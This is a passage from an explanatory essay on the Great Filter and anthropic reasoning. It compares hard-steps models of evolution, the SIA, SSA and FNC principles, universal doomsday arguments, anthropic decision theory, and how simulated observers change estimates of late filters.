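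The very low estimates in the table depend heavily on the prior. Raising the upper limit on waiting times would make intelligent life look even rarer, with no new fossil evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that with four transitions, the limit would have to fall to about 4 billion years per step for the success rate to have a 50% chance of exceeding 10%. They consider such a limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

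### How quickly life began

The early origin of life looks like better evidence that at least one step was easy. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), by the astronomer David Kipping, treats the rates of both life's origin and the later evolution of intelligence as unknown. It finds odds of at least 3 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like ours, or 9 to 1 if the more disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago are counted as signs of life. Kipping raised these odds to 13 to 1 in 2025, after a new estimate placed the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago. The 2020 paper put the odds that intelligence rarely evolves at only 3 to 2.

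A rough calculation shows how odds of this size arise. Suppose that life appeared within 0.4 billion years of Earth's formation and our civilization after 4.5 billion. If the origin of life and intelligence were the only hard steps, life was equally likely to start at any time in those 4.5 billion years, so the chance of such an early start was about 9%. If the origin of life was easy, an early start was almost certain, so the evidence favours an easy origin by about 11 to 1. With five hard steps, starting with the origin of life, the chance of such an early start rises to 31%, and the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

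A step that happened quickly can still have been improbable if it had to happen quickly or not at all. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes a critical step that competes with a faster transition to a dead end. For example, early life might have settled on a simpler genetic system that could never support complex organisms. If the critical step has rate λ and the dead end has rate μ, the critical step happens first with probability λ ÷ (λ + μ), and when it does, it takes 1 ÷ (λ + μ) on average. When μ is large, this average time is short even if λ is tiny. So Kipping's odds favour an easy origin of life only if early Earth had no such dead end.

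### A history without hard steps

A more basic objection concerns Carter's first possibility, fast evolution, which he rejected because he could think of no particular reason for a long delay. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) think geology provides one. For much of its history, Earth was not habitable for the organisms whose late arrival Carter wanted to explain.

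Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had practically none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Permanent human settlements need at least 53–59% of today's level, and open fires need about 88%. By that measure, Earth has been suitable for people for only the last 9% of its history.

This changes the count of hard steps. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and has another billion to run, the formula gives 1.4 ÷ (n + 1) = 1, or n = 0.4, and there is no longer a late arrival to explain. If five hard steps were all completed within such a window, the probability that they finished in its first 0.4 billion years would be about 0.2%. A single hard step completed within the window would finish that early 29% of the time, even if its expected wait were a trillion years.

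Mills and his co-authors also question whether a transition that appears only once in the tree of life must have been improbable, since other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. *Paulinella*, a genus of amoebae with only three known species, acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done the same. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

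A step may also have happened only once because the first success prevented others. The first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis could have outcompeted any that began to evolve the ability later, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. So the five most popular candidates for hard steps (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans) could each have been likely to happen at least once.

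Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. If the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, their account merely replaces a biological hard step with a geological one, though they argue that the rise may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed. Carter had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2007 by treating the oxygen as a result of the steps. He drew on a suggestion by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf that sexual reproduction led to a greater variety of life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. If that is correct, the wait for oxygen was part of the wait for biology, and the full window still applies.

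Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested the effect of oxygen in their own model. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was plentiful, about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. This made fast rates much more plausible, but the probability that the chance of success was below 10⁻¹² stayed above 60%. As before, the data could not rule out arbitrarily slow steps. So Mills and his co-authors remove much of the reason for believing in hard steps, but they do not show that the steps were easy.

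In a recent response, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the transitions to the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair, were hard because of their structure. Cells use the genetic code to translate stretches of DNA into proteins, but the DNA itself specifies the machinery that does the translating. Neither the code nor this machinery, its interpreter, is useful without the other. If a code C specifies the interpreter, I = f(C), and the interpreter sustains the code, C = g(I), evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations at once and then keep it stable. They conjecture that only narrow evolutionary paths lead to such a pair. This is a reason to expect difficulty that doesn't depend on dates, but they don't estimate how long the search would take.

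Even a reliable estimate for Earth might not apply to other planets. According to a letter in *Inference*, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver sees no good reason to think that the major transitions in our evolution happen elsewhere. If other planets have different routes to intelligence, the difficulty of ours doesn't determine how hard it is for intelligence to evolve overall. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors answer that if a much easier route existed, most observers would have evolved that way, and we should expect to have done so too.

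### The same dates under SIA

Carter's argument and Grace's start from opposite views of what our existence shows. Carter imagines someone who suspects either mice or rats of stealing grain and sets a trap too small for a rat. Catching a mouse in it is no evidence that mice are the main culprits. Likewise, he argues, finding life on our own planet is no evidence that life is common, because observers can only find themselves on a planet with life. But he allows an exception if mice are very rare in the barn, since the trap might then have stayed empty. Under SIA, we in effect reason as if the trap could have stayed empty, so our existence is evidence for worlds where observers arise easily.

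The two approaches differ by a single factor. Write F for the chance of completing every step in time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide the probability of the dates by F, to correct for the fact that only successful planets have observers. SIA multiplies by the number of civilizations in our situation, which is proportional to F for a given number of suitable planets. So

weight under SIA = prior × (probability of the dates ÷ F) × F = prior × probability of the dates

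The correction disappears, and you may read Earth's history as though someone had picked the planet without knowing that it would produce observers. With a log-uniform prior on each expected wait, the probability that a step which took t years has an expected wait longer than W is then

1 − exp(−t ÷ W)

In the chronology above, eukaryotes took 2 billion years to appear after the origin of life. There is only a 2% probability that this step typically takes more than 100 billion years, and a 0.2% probability that it typically takes more than a trillion. When Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors ran their model with SIA, the model likewise excluded extremely slow steps. They accept that SIA would greatly undermine their conclusion, but set SIA aside because it has strange consequences elsewhere.

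In their four-step table, SIA shifts the odds far more than the dates do. The prior odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the chance of success is below 10⁻¹² rather than above 1%. The dates raise those odds to about 3,300 to 1, roughly a thousandfold increase. SIA then weights each hypothesis by its chance of success, which shifts the odds the other way by a factor of at least ten billion, to at least 3 million to 1 in favour of the higher chance.

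Even that comparison overstates the strength of the fossil evidence. As long as all the steps remain hard, the fossil dates are equally probable however long the expected waits, so they don't count against SIA's preference for easier steps. They start to count against it only when the expected waits become shorter than the times the steps took on Earth. At that point, most Earth-like planets would produce a civilization.

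The absence of expanding civilizations is compatible with easy evolutionary steps if q, the fraction of civilizations that go on to expand, is small enough. Otherwise, the steps must be hard. In the Center on Long-Term Risk simulations, where q is at least 1%, the best-fitting world has five hard steps with an average expected wait of 75 billion years. Only about four in a billion suitable planets would complete them in time.

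### Evidence strong enough to outweigh SIA

The case for hard steps could still outweigh the SIA argument if there were strong enough evidence for them from outside our own history, most obviously from biochemistry. If chemists came to believe that life begins on almost no planets, how confident would they have to be?

Two possible worlds both satisfy Hanson's limit of 10⁻²² for e × q. In one, life is so hard to start that e is 10⁻²², and civilizations that reach our stage usually expand. In the other, one star in ten produces a human-stage civilization, and q is at most 10⁻²¹. SIA favours the second world by a factor of 10²¹. If the chemical evidence leaves only a one-in-a-million chance that life starts easily, and there is an independent one-in-a-million chance of a barrier that stops practically every civilization from expanding, the prior odds against the second world are about 10¹²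 to 1. After applying SIA, the odds are about 10⁹ to 1 in its favour.

To reverse this, the product of the two small probabilities would have to be below 10⁻²¹. Evidence about chemistry alone can't easily push it that low, because showing that one particular route is hopeless does little to reduce the chance that everyone has overlooked an easy one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, so finding the right one by random search would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Most real proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has selected chains whose physical forces guide them to the right shape. A calculation that left out this mechanism would be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example to argue that the first steps towards life could have been very slow, because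 natural selection did not yet exist to guide the search. That may be right, but it depends on the assumption that nothing else narrowed the search.

A general proof would be more useful than a long list of failed experiments, because it would cover unknown routes to life as well as known ones. It would have to show that every chemical system able to evolve must first solve the problem of code and interpreter that Prokopenko and colleagues describe, and that natural processes solve it only by an astronomically lucky accident. The chance of an error in its assumptions would also have to be small enough to offset the advantage SIA gives to easy life. If large late filters are even slightly plausible, hardly any conclusion in biology could meet that standard.

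## How the conclusion depends on the anthropic principle

The factor of 10²¹ that outweighed the chemistry comes entirely from SIA, so anyone who rejects SIA needs to know what the alternatives imply. Grace's honours thesis applies SIA and two rivals, SSA and FNC, to the Great Filter. She concludes that SIA and FNC reliably raise our estimate of the risk of human extinction, while SSA gives different results for some parameters. At most one of the three can be correct, but she thinks we should expect more extinction risk as long as we are confident that one of them is, even if we don't know which. That advice depends on the three principles giving similar results, and the results under SSA can be completely different.

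### Why FNC usually agrees with SIA

Under FNC, you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has from 1 to 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 5% to 6.9%.

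But you know much more than that. You know that someone with your age, your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding got the sequence. Let ε be the tiny chance that a given subject matches all of this. The chance that at least one of n subjects does so is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ n × ε

Each possible n therefore gains weight in proportion to n, as under SIA, and the probability of 20 subjects rises to 9.5%. In Grace's filter problem, n is the number of planets at the human stage, so FNC gives the same odds as SIA, 1:1:N. Under FNC, you don't have to choose a reference class or think of yourself as a random draw.

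The two rules give different answers when ε × n is no longer small. If each human-stage planet in the three-planet example had a 50% chance of producing someone with your exact memories, the chance that such a person exists would be 1/2 with either early filter and 7/8 with the late one. The probability of the late filter would then be 47% instead of 60%. If every such planet were certain to produce someone with your exact memories, the probability would stay at 1/3.

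The real ε is far too small for this to matter in a universe of ordinary size. Neal assumes one bit of memory for each of the brain's hundred billion neurons, which gives about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. A duplicate of you becomes likely only in a universe about 10^29,999,999,958 times as large as the part we can observe. But FNC fails in an infinite universe, for the reason given earlier, unless one replaces totals with densities.

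### SSA with different reference classes

SSA gives each world a weight of k/n, where n is the size of the reference class and k is the number of its members in your situation. If the class contains only human-stage observers, n equals k in every world, so every weight is 1. Your estimate of the late filter then doesn't change, as under the rule Brewer and colleagues proposed.

Adding other observers changes this. The table uses Grace's three equally likely filters, which fall before life, before intelligence and before colonization. Each planet again counts as one observer at every stage it reaches, except in the row for large expanding civilizations.

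| Rule and reference class | P(late filter), 3 planets | P(late filter), 1,000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, human stage only | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, human stage and earlier | 40% | 50% |
| SSA, human stage and later | 43% | 50% |
| SSA, all three stages | 45% | 60% |
| SSA, human stage and later, expanding civilizations a million times as populous | 60% | 99.8% |
| SIA or FNC | 60% | 99.8% |

If the simpler creatures that came before us count as observers, the fact that we are people is evidence against a filter between them and us. If a thousand planets have simple observers and only one has people, a random observer would almost certainly be a simple one. Our being people therefore nearly rules out the filter before intelligence. The filter before life and the late filter are then equally likely, because simple observers and people are equally common under both.

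Later observers have a stronger effect because there could be so many of them. Let an expanding civilization have R times as many members as a human-stage one. With human-stage and later observers in the class, the odds of the late filter against either early one are

N/(N + R) : 1/(1 + R) = N × (1 + R)/(N + R) : 1

This is close to N, the same shift as under SIA, when R is much larger than N, but only about 1 + R when R is much smaller than N. A galaxy-wide civilization could easily have a billion times our population, so SSA can lead to a conclusion nearly as pessimistic as SIA's, provided the civilization's members belong in your reference class.

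Grace finds that, in general, SSA affects estimates only for steps between stages that the reference class at least partly includes. If the class stops at people much like us who have survived a few more centuries, SSA raises the estimated risks of those centuries but doesn't change the estimates for later obstacles. A follower of SSA therefore has to decide whether the inhabitants of an expanding civilization are observers one might have been, which astronomical evidence cannot settle.

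### Universal doomsday

If the reference class includes people in other civilizations, SSA can also support a late filter without relying on the empty sky. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) considers a universe with infinitely many civilizations, some short-lived and some that spread across their galaxies. Unless the large ones are extremely rare, nearly everyone lives in one of them, and late in its history. We don't, and under SSA this is strong evidence that large civilizations are rare everywhere, which the paper calls a "universal doomsday".

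The classic doomsday argument raises the probability of anything that could cause an early end, while this one does so only for dangers that civilizations share. Knobe and colleagues give the example of asteroids. The argument gives us no more reason to worry that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth, because its orbit has no bearing on the fate of other civilizations. But it should increase our credence that planetary systems generally form with more asteroids than we have detected. A large late filter is a shared danger, since it has to stop almost every civilization that reaches our stage.

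*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) objects to one step. Knobe and his co-authors apply Bayes's rule directly to the frequency of short-lived civilizations, when they should apply it to rival theories about that frequency. The paper accepts the conclusion once someone restates the argument in this way. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, carry out the corrected calculation. If a fraction q of civilizations become large, with R times as many members as the others, the chance that a random individual lives as early as we do is

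P(early | q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q × (R − 1))

When q × R is large, this is roughly 1 ÷ (q × R). R is the same for every q, so the update divides the prior probability of each q by q. Olson and Ord's calculation also divides by q, although it uses SIA.

Olson and Ord's argument requires an unoccupied region of space and great uncertainty about how often civilizations arise. The argument by Gerig and colleagues requires only our early position, and it would still hold if we discovered aliens at our own stage. Adding SIA cancels their argument, as it does the classic one. Gerig and his two co-authors disagree about whether to accept SIA.

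How pessimistic the result is depends on the prior, as it did with SIA. Gerig and his co-authors consider several independent threats, with every survival rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for each. Their formula gives these chances that our civilization becomes large:

| Number of threats | Before the update | After, R = 1 million | After, R = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 5% |
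| 2 | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

Under the classic argument, the 50% in the top row would fall to about one in a million, or one in a billion for the larger R. The universal version lowers it less because civilizations can have different fates, so our early position doesn't imply that all of them fail.

The results worsen sharply if the number of threats is uncertain. Consider two priors that both average about three threats and assume that half of all civilizations survive any given threat. Under both, the chance of surviving everything is roughly 40%. If the probability of additional threats falls off as a bell curve, the updated chance is about 2%. If it falls off more slowly, by a quarter for each extra threat, the updated chance is about four in a million with R at a billion. The difference comes from the small probability of facing dozens of threats, which hardly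 affects the original estimate.

### Alone in the universe under SSA

Tristan Cook's simulation for the Center on Long-Term Risk appears to give a more optimistic result under SSA. With human-stage observers as the reference class, Cook finds a probability of about 85% that no other expanding civilization lies in our future light cone. The probability is 64% with a prior more favourable to life and 92% with a less favourable one. Under SIA, it is below 0.1% with all three priors.

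SSA gives no extra weight to worlds with many civilizations like ours, so the prior chance that life is very rare remains. It does favour worlds where our date is typical, but in Cook's simulation our date is typical even without the deadline that Hanson and his co-authors proposed, if planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life.

This result depends on what one assumes about such planets. In one test, Cook starts with only a 0.3% probability that the longest-lived habitable planets last less than 10 billion years. SSA raises that to 55%, and the probability that we are alone drops to about 58%. Someone certain that long-lived planets can support advanced life should conclude that other expanding civilizations probably lie in our future. Cook also thinks Hanson's group switched reference classes, counting hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets like Earth, then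 judging our earliness against civilizations on all planets.

We can infer little about our own chance of expanding from being alone, though, because life may rarely start and the few civilizations that arise may still almost never spread. If the reference class contains only human-stage observers and expanding civilizations are rare, the weight of a world doesn't depend on q, so our estimate of q doesn't change. If the class also includes the members of expanding civilizations, Cook again finds that we are probably alone (89% on the middle prior). But the weight is now the number of civilizations like ours divided by the volume that expanding civilizations eventually occupy. When expanding civilizations are rare, that volume is proportional to q × v³, so the update divides by q and by the cube of the speed, as Olson and Ord's does.

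### Decisions that count once per copy

Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT), originated by Stuart Armstrong, avoids the choice between these probabilities by asking which policy would be best if everyone in your situation followed it. The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal describes, shows how this works. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. At each waking they offer her a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if heads.

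If she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and considers one bet in isolation, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. Under SIA, tails has a probability of 2/3, so she expects to gain 33 cents and accepts. Under ADT she keeps the 1/2 but notices that her decision applies twice after tails:

1/2 × (2 × $2) − 1/2 × $3 = +$0.50

She accepts, as she would under SIA. Applied to the filter, the same reasoning gives more weight to worlds with many copies of us. But Lukas Finnveden points out that each copy has less influence if the filter is late. Take two worlds that you consider equally likely:

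| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Human-stage civilizations | 100 | 100 million |
| Chance q that each expands | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Expanding civilizations | 100 | 100 |
| Share of available space for each | 1% | 1% |
| Total space that a shared policy affects | 100% | 100% |

The late-filter world has a million times as many civilizations making your decision, each with a millionth of the chance to shape the long-term future. For a total consequentialist, who adds up all the good in every place, these effects cancel, so the worlds deserve attention in proportion to their ordinary prior probabilities. SIA leads to the same choices through a different calculation. It makes the late-filter world a million times more probable, but each civilization there still has a millionth of the influence. In Olson and Ord's terms, SIA turns P(q) into P(q) ÷ q, and weighting by q, the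 chance of expanding, turns it back into P(q).

Cook's simulation shows how much the choice of anthropic principle matters. In the world that best fits SIA, 2.5% of human-stage civilizations expand, and each of those gets about 0.1% of its future light cone. A total utilitarian using ADT would give great weight to another world, in which about 90% of human-stage civilizations expand but only about 150 expanding ones appear in each volume the size of the observable universe. An expanding civilization from Earth would reach 31% of its future light cone there. This utilitarian would plan for a future in which humanity probably spreads, while a follower of SIA with the same values would call that future unlikely.

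The cancellation holds only for efforts that improve what an expanding civilization does, or that multiply the chance of expanding, q, by a fixed factor. If we could instead add one in ten thousand to q, late-filter worlds would matter far more, as long as they had space to fill. But if only one civilization in a million gets past the filter, an effort that most of the others could also have made is unlikely to raise q by that much.

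The conclusion also depends on what you value. If you care only about people alive now, the extra copies of you in late-filter worlds still count, and their poor long-term prospects don't reduce what each can do for its contemporaries. Finnveden notes that your influence then comes mostly from worlds where we are unlikely ever to leave the solar system. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average quality of lives, has more influence where there are few other civilizations. Cook calculates that an average utilitarian should act as though there is an 89% chance we are alone.

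So ADT can show that a grim estimate of q needn't change anyone's priorities much, but the estimate is just as grim for someone who wants to know what will happen.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, which Ćirković discusses at length. In the year 2100, physicists have two equally plausible theories of everything. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely. If they ran the experiment anyway, and it favoured the smaller universe with a one-in-a-million chance of error, the philosopher would still prefer the larger one by about a million to one.

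Neal thinks this story mixes the question of how large the universe is with the question of how densely observers occupy a universe of a given size. He finds no clear answer about size. He considers Olum's suggestion of giving larger universes lower prior probabilities to offset SIA rather contrived, but he also sees no basis for any particular prior on size. He is much more confident about density, which is what the filter argument concerns.

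Neal imagines, as a test, that a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, and that we can talk to them. He applies the test to a theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow part of the galaxy, but it works equally well for the filter. Suppose people appear on one planet in a thousand if the filter is early and on every planet if it is late. The beings in the Sun would not have expected people nearby if the filter was early, so if they start at even odds, finding us makes them favour a late filter by a thousand to one. We have the same information, but if we use SSA with only human-stage observers in the reference class, we stay at even odds.

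A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting everyone in one reference class. With s beings per star and h people per inhabited planet, both groups then favour the late filter by

(1,000 × s + h) ÷ (s + h) to 1

With billions of people per planet, these odds are almost exactly even if there are a dozen beings per star, and close to a thousand to one if there are trillions. The evidence for a late filter would then depend on how many beings the Sun has, which seems irrelevant to what stops planets from producing people or people from expanding. SIA gives a thousand to one however many of these beings there are. This is the strongest reason I know from the literature on density to prefer SIA here.

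Neal nonetheless admits that SIA and FNC can lead to presumptuous conclusions about density too. Someone might calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then repeat the calculation with a better theory of gravity and get a billion. Allowing for mistakes, they might consider the two answers equally likely. Before they checked their arithmetic, FNC would make them a million times more confident in the larger answer.

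The empty sky limits this effect, because if the galaxy had too many civilizations, they would have interfered with us. In Neal's model, V summarizes how many times and places could have produced a species able to interfere with us. The table tracks his average estimates of two factors, one in the chance that intelligence arises and the other in the chance that a species then spreads or makes contact. Both start at 0.111.

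| V | Factor in intelligence arising | Factor in spreading or making contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

As V grows, FNC stops raising our estimate of the factor behind us and starts lowering our estimate of the one ahead. The same observation therefore makes FNC's conclusions less presumptuous about biology and more pessimistic about the future.

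### What each side has to accept

Ćirković regards SIA as an ad hoc way to escape the classic doomsday argument. He objects that using it would have steered astronomers away from theories on which planetary systems are unusual, although there is some evidence that stars with planets have an unusual chemical composition. This objection is fairly weak, because evidence about the Sun can offset the effect of SIA. If only the one star in twenty with a special composition could have habitable planets, SIA would count against that theory by a factor of 20, but finding that the Sun has this composition would count in its favor by the same factor.

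He also argues that if we count only observers within our cosmic horizon, SIA predicts a universe without such horizons, contrary to the evidence found since 1998 that expansion is accelerating. This is a more serious failure, but it depends on counting only those observers, and a supporter of SIA can reject that restriction. His complaint that SIA lets people learn about the cosmos without observing it is harder to answer, and it also applies to the filter argument.

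SSA has its own strange consequences. Ćirković quotes a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which a world government faces possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance. The government firmly resolves that if a burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. With a single burst and a thousandfold increase, SSA turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the burst into 9 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.9%. The resolution seems to have protected everyone from the burst. Ćirković replies that this is not a contradiction, since the later colonists do nothing to prevent the burst that led to their existence, and that the probabilities only reflect our ignorance. Under SIA, the probability stays at 90%.

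A follower of SSA can avoid this result by leaving the colonists out of the reference class. But leaving out later observers also removes the main reason SSA favours a late filter, and a class that includes only people like us leads to the disagreement with Neal's companions. Neal adds that the choice of class reflects no belief about the world, so it should not affect our beliefs about matters of fact.

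These considerations favour SIA or FNC for the filter problem, but they fall well short of proof, and even a little doubt has a large effect on the forecast. In the example with 1,000 planets, our chance of expanding is 0.3% under SIA and 67% under SSA with only human-stage observers. Someone who gives SIA a 90% probability of being the right rule, and that version of SSA the other 10%, should put the chance at

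0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 67% ≈ 7%

Increasing the number of planets to 10²⁰ would reduce SIA's contribution to practically nothing, but the total would still be 6.7%.

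## Simulated observers as a way out

Grace's argument assumes that everyone who seems to live on a young planet with no sign of other civilizations really does. But expanding civilizations might run computer simulations of the past, with conscious inhabitants who take their surroundings to be real. A universe full of expanding civilizations could then contain more people in our apparent position than a universe where nobody expands, in which case SIA would favour it.

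### Bostrom's three options

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003, which concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilization at our stage survives to technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilization runs many simulations of people like its ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two statements are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. A catastrophic late filter would make the first statement true. Bostrom's argument doesn't show which of the three is true. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom gave the third a probability of about 20%.

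The imbalance could be huge because simulating a life might take very few resources. Bostrom estimated that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, would be enough to simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. In the Center on Long-Term Risk report, Cook allows for 10¹² by the time humanity expands, so simulating them all would take a 10⁻¹⁷ share of the supercluster's resources for one second. Repeating this a trillion trillion times would occupy the whole supercluster for about four months, or a millionth of it for about 300,000 years.

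### How the odds reverse

Unlike Bostrom's original argument, SIA strongly favours one of the three options. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) discuss this in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which asks whether human evolution shows that artificial intelligence is feasible. They first reach a result like Grace's. Someone might initially give only 0.1% credence to explanations of the empty sky that let civilizations like ours arise reliably, such as the impossibility of space travel. After applying SIA, that person would prefer those explanations to the view that intelligence is rare.

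But this reasoning assumes that our observations of an old, empty galaxy accurately describe unsimulated reality. Shulman and Bostrom point out that SIA undermines that assumption. If simulated people could outnumber unsimulated ones by many orders of magnitude, SIA turns even a small initial credence that we are simulated into extreme confidence.

Xu illustrates the size of the effect by comparing two possibilities. In the first, civilizations like ours are common but a late filter stops them all. In the second, expanding civilizations fill the galaxies and run simulations, which contain a trillion people in our apparent position for every such person in the first. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, SIA makes the second a trillion times more likely. Suppose instead that you began a million to one in favour of the late filter:

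late filter : expansion with simulations = 10⁶ × 1 : 1 × 10¹² = 1 : 10⁶

You would end up a million to one against it.

### Late filters in unsimulated reality

This reversal doesn't bring back the early filter. The table again uses Hanson's universe of 10²² stars, on the assumption that each expanding civilization simulates a history like ours a trillion trillion times. Each history, simulated or not, counts as one civilization in our apparent position.

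| World | Unsimulated civilizations at our stage | Expanding civilizations | Simulated histories | Total in our apparent position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early filter, e = 10⁻²², q near 1 | 1 | 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ + 1 |
| late filter, e = 0.1, q = 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ | 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ + 10²¹ |
| expansion impossible, e = 0.1, q = 0 | 10²¹ | 0 | 0 | 10²¹ |

Without simulations, SIA favours the second world over the first by 10²¹ to 1. With them, the ratio is only 1.001 to 1, because both worlds produce one expanding civilization and so the same number of simulated people. The third world, where nobody expands, is about a thousand times less likely than either.

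Under SIA, then, the number of expanding civilizations matters, but only up to a point. Xu argues that there should be enough of them to claim nearly all the resources available for simulations, which takes roughly one for each region that a civilization could reach. Any more would add hardly any simulated people. It therefore makes little difference whether a few civilizations arise and usually expand, or a vast number arise and almost never do. Xu concludes that SIA should lead us to believe we are in a simulation, "without strong views on late filters for unsimulated reality".

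The same thing happens in Olson and Ord's model. If each expanding civilization runs S simulations of a civilization like ours, then every unsimulated civilization at our stage accounts for an average of 1 + q × S civilizations in our apparent position. Their update divided the prior probability of q by q because it counted only the 1. Including the simulations gives

P(q) → P(q) × (1 + q × S) ÷ q = P(q) × (1/q + S)

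before rescaling. The 1/q represents unsimulated civilizations and the S simulated ones. When S is much larger than 1/q, the bracket is almost the same for every q, so the estimate hardly moves. With even odds between q = 0.5 and q = 0.001, SIA originally lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.002. With a thousand simulations per expanding civilization it lowers the average only to 0.17, and with a million it leaves it at 0.25.

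Cook finds that SIA no longer implies doom once the Center on Long-Term Risk model includes simulated observers. He considers civilizations that simulate their own past and others that simulate a representative sample of civilizations. Either kind may run a fixed number of simulations or a number proportional to its resources. If the number is fixed, a world's weight gains a factor of q for both kinds of simulation, which cancels the division by q. In every version, SIA still gives a probability of no more than 0.2% that we are alone in the observable universe.

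### The future of a simulated civilization

"No doom" here describes the prospects of unsimulated civilizations, and ours could be much worse if we are simulated. Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) that most simulations of people like us probably end early, because simulating a civilization that has spread across the stars would take far more computing power than simulating one at our stage. A simulation that contained a planet-sized computer, for example, would probably need at least a planet-sized computer to run it. Errors would also accumulate, so a long simulation might drift away from the history its makers wanted to study.

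A follower of SIA should therefore expect that we will never reach even the simulated stars, perhaps because someone will switch the simulation off. This forecast for us is similar to Grace's, so one could call whatever stops us a late filter and say that the simulation hypothesis explains her conclusion instead of undercutting it. But the forecast gives no reason to think that unsimulated civilizations destroy themselves or that space travel is hard.

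Some simulated histories might end in catastrophe before anyone switched them off. Cook suggests that expanding civilizations could simulate others to learn about neighbours they may meet. They would have reason to focus on periods when a civilization might destroy itself, since those periods determine which neighbours survive.

The empty sky would also need a different explanation. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* suggests that most simulations would fake outer space because that takes fewer resources, and that the simulators may prefer to watch us without outside interference. If so, the empty sky is evidence about how they built the simulation, and we can't simply use it to limit e × q outside the simulation.

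### How unlikely simulations would have to be

Such simulations might be impossible, or the people in them might have no experiences. Mature civilizations might also decide not to run them. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that such civilizations should consider the risk that creating simulations would cause their own world to be terminated, which gives us a reason to doubt that anyone runs them.

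Under SIA, these doubts matter only if they are extreme. If S is uncertain in a way that doesn't depend on q, the formula uses the average of S. A one-in-a-million chance that each expanding civilization runs a trillion simulations with conscious inhabitants gives an average S of a million, enough to cancel the shift in the example above. Finnveden supposes a 1% chance that 1% of all civilizations eventually run a billion simulations each, which gives an average of 100,000 simulated civilizations for every unsimulated one. Greene's argument would have to persuade practically everyone, because a few exceptions could still produce most of the people in our position.

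Grace's shift holds only if the average S is small compared with the prior average of 1/q, which is about 500 in the example. If S could be as high as 10²⁴, the probability that anyone runs the simulations would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻²².

The threshold is less extreme for someone who already takes huge late filters seriously. A 1% prior probability that q is 10⁻²¹ makes the average of 1/q about 10¹⁹, so the late filter would keep its advantage if the probability of simulations were below 1 in 100,000. But S could be far larger than 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA also favours hypotheses on which simulators have more computing power, so even a small probability of arbitrarily vast computation can dominate the result.

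Birch (2012) objects in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* that the simulation argument relies on our evidence about the physical limits of computation while casting doubt on our evidence about what we are made of. This is a good reason to distrust any particular value of S, since the computers outside a simulation might obey different physics. The objection helps Grace's argument less, because under SIA even a small probability that S is enormous is enough to weaken that argument.

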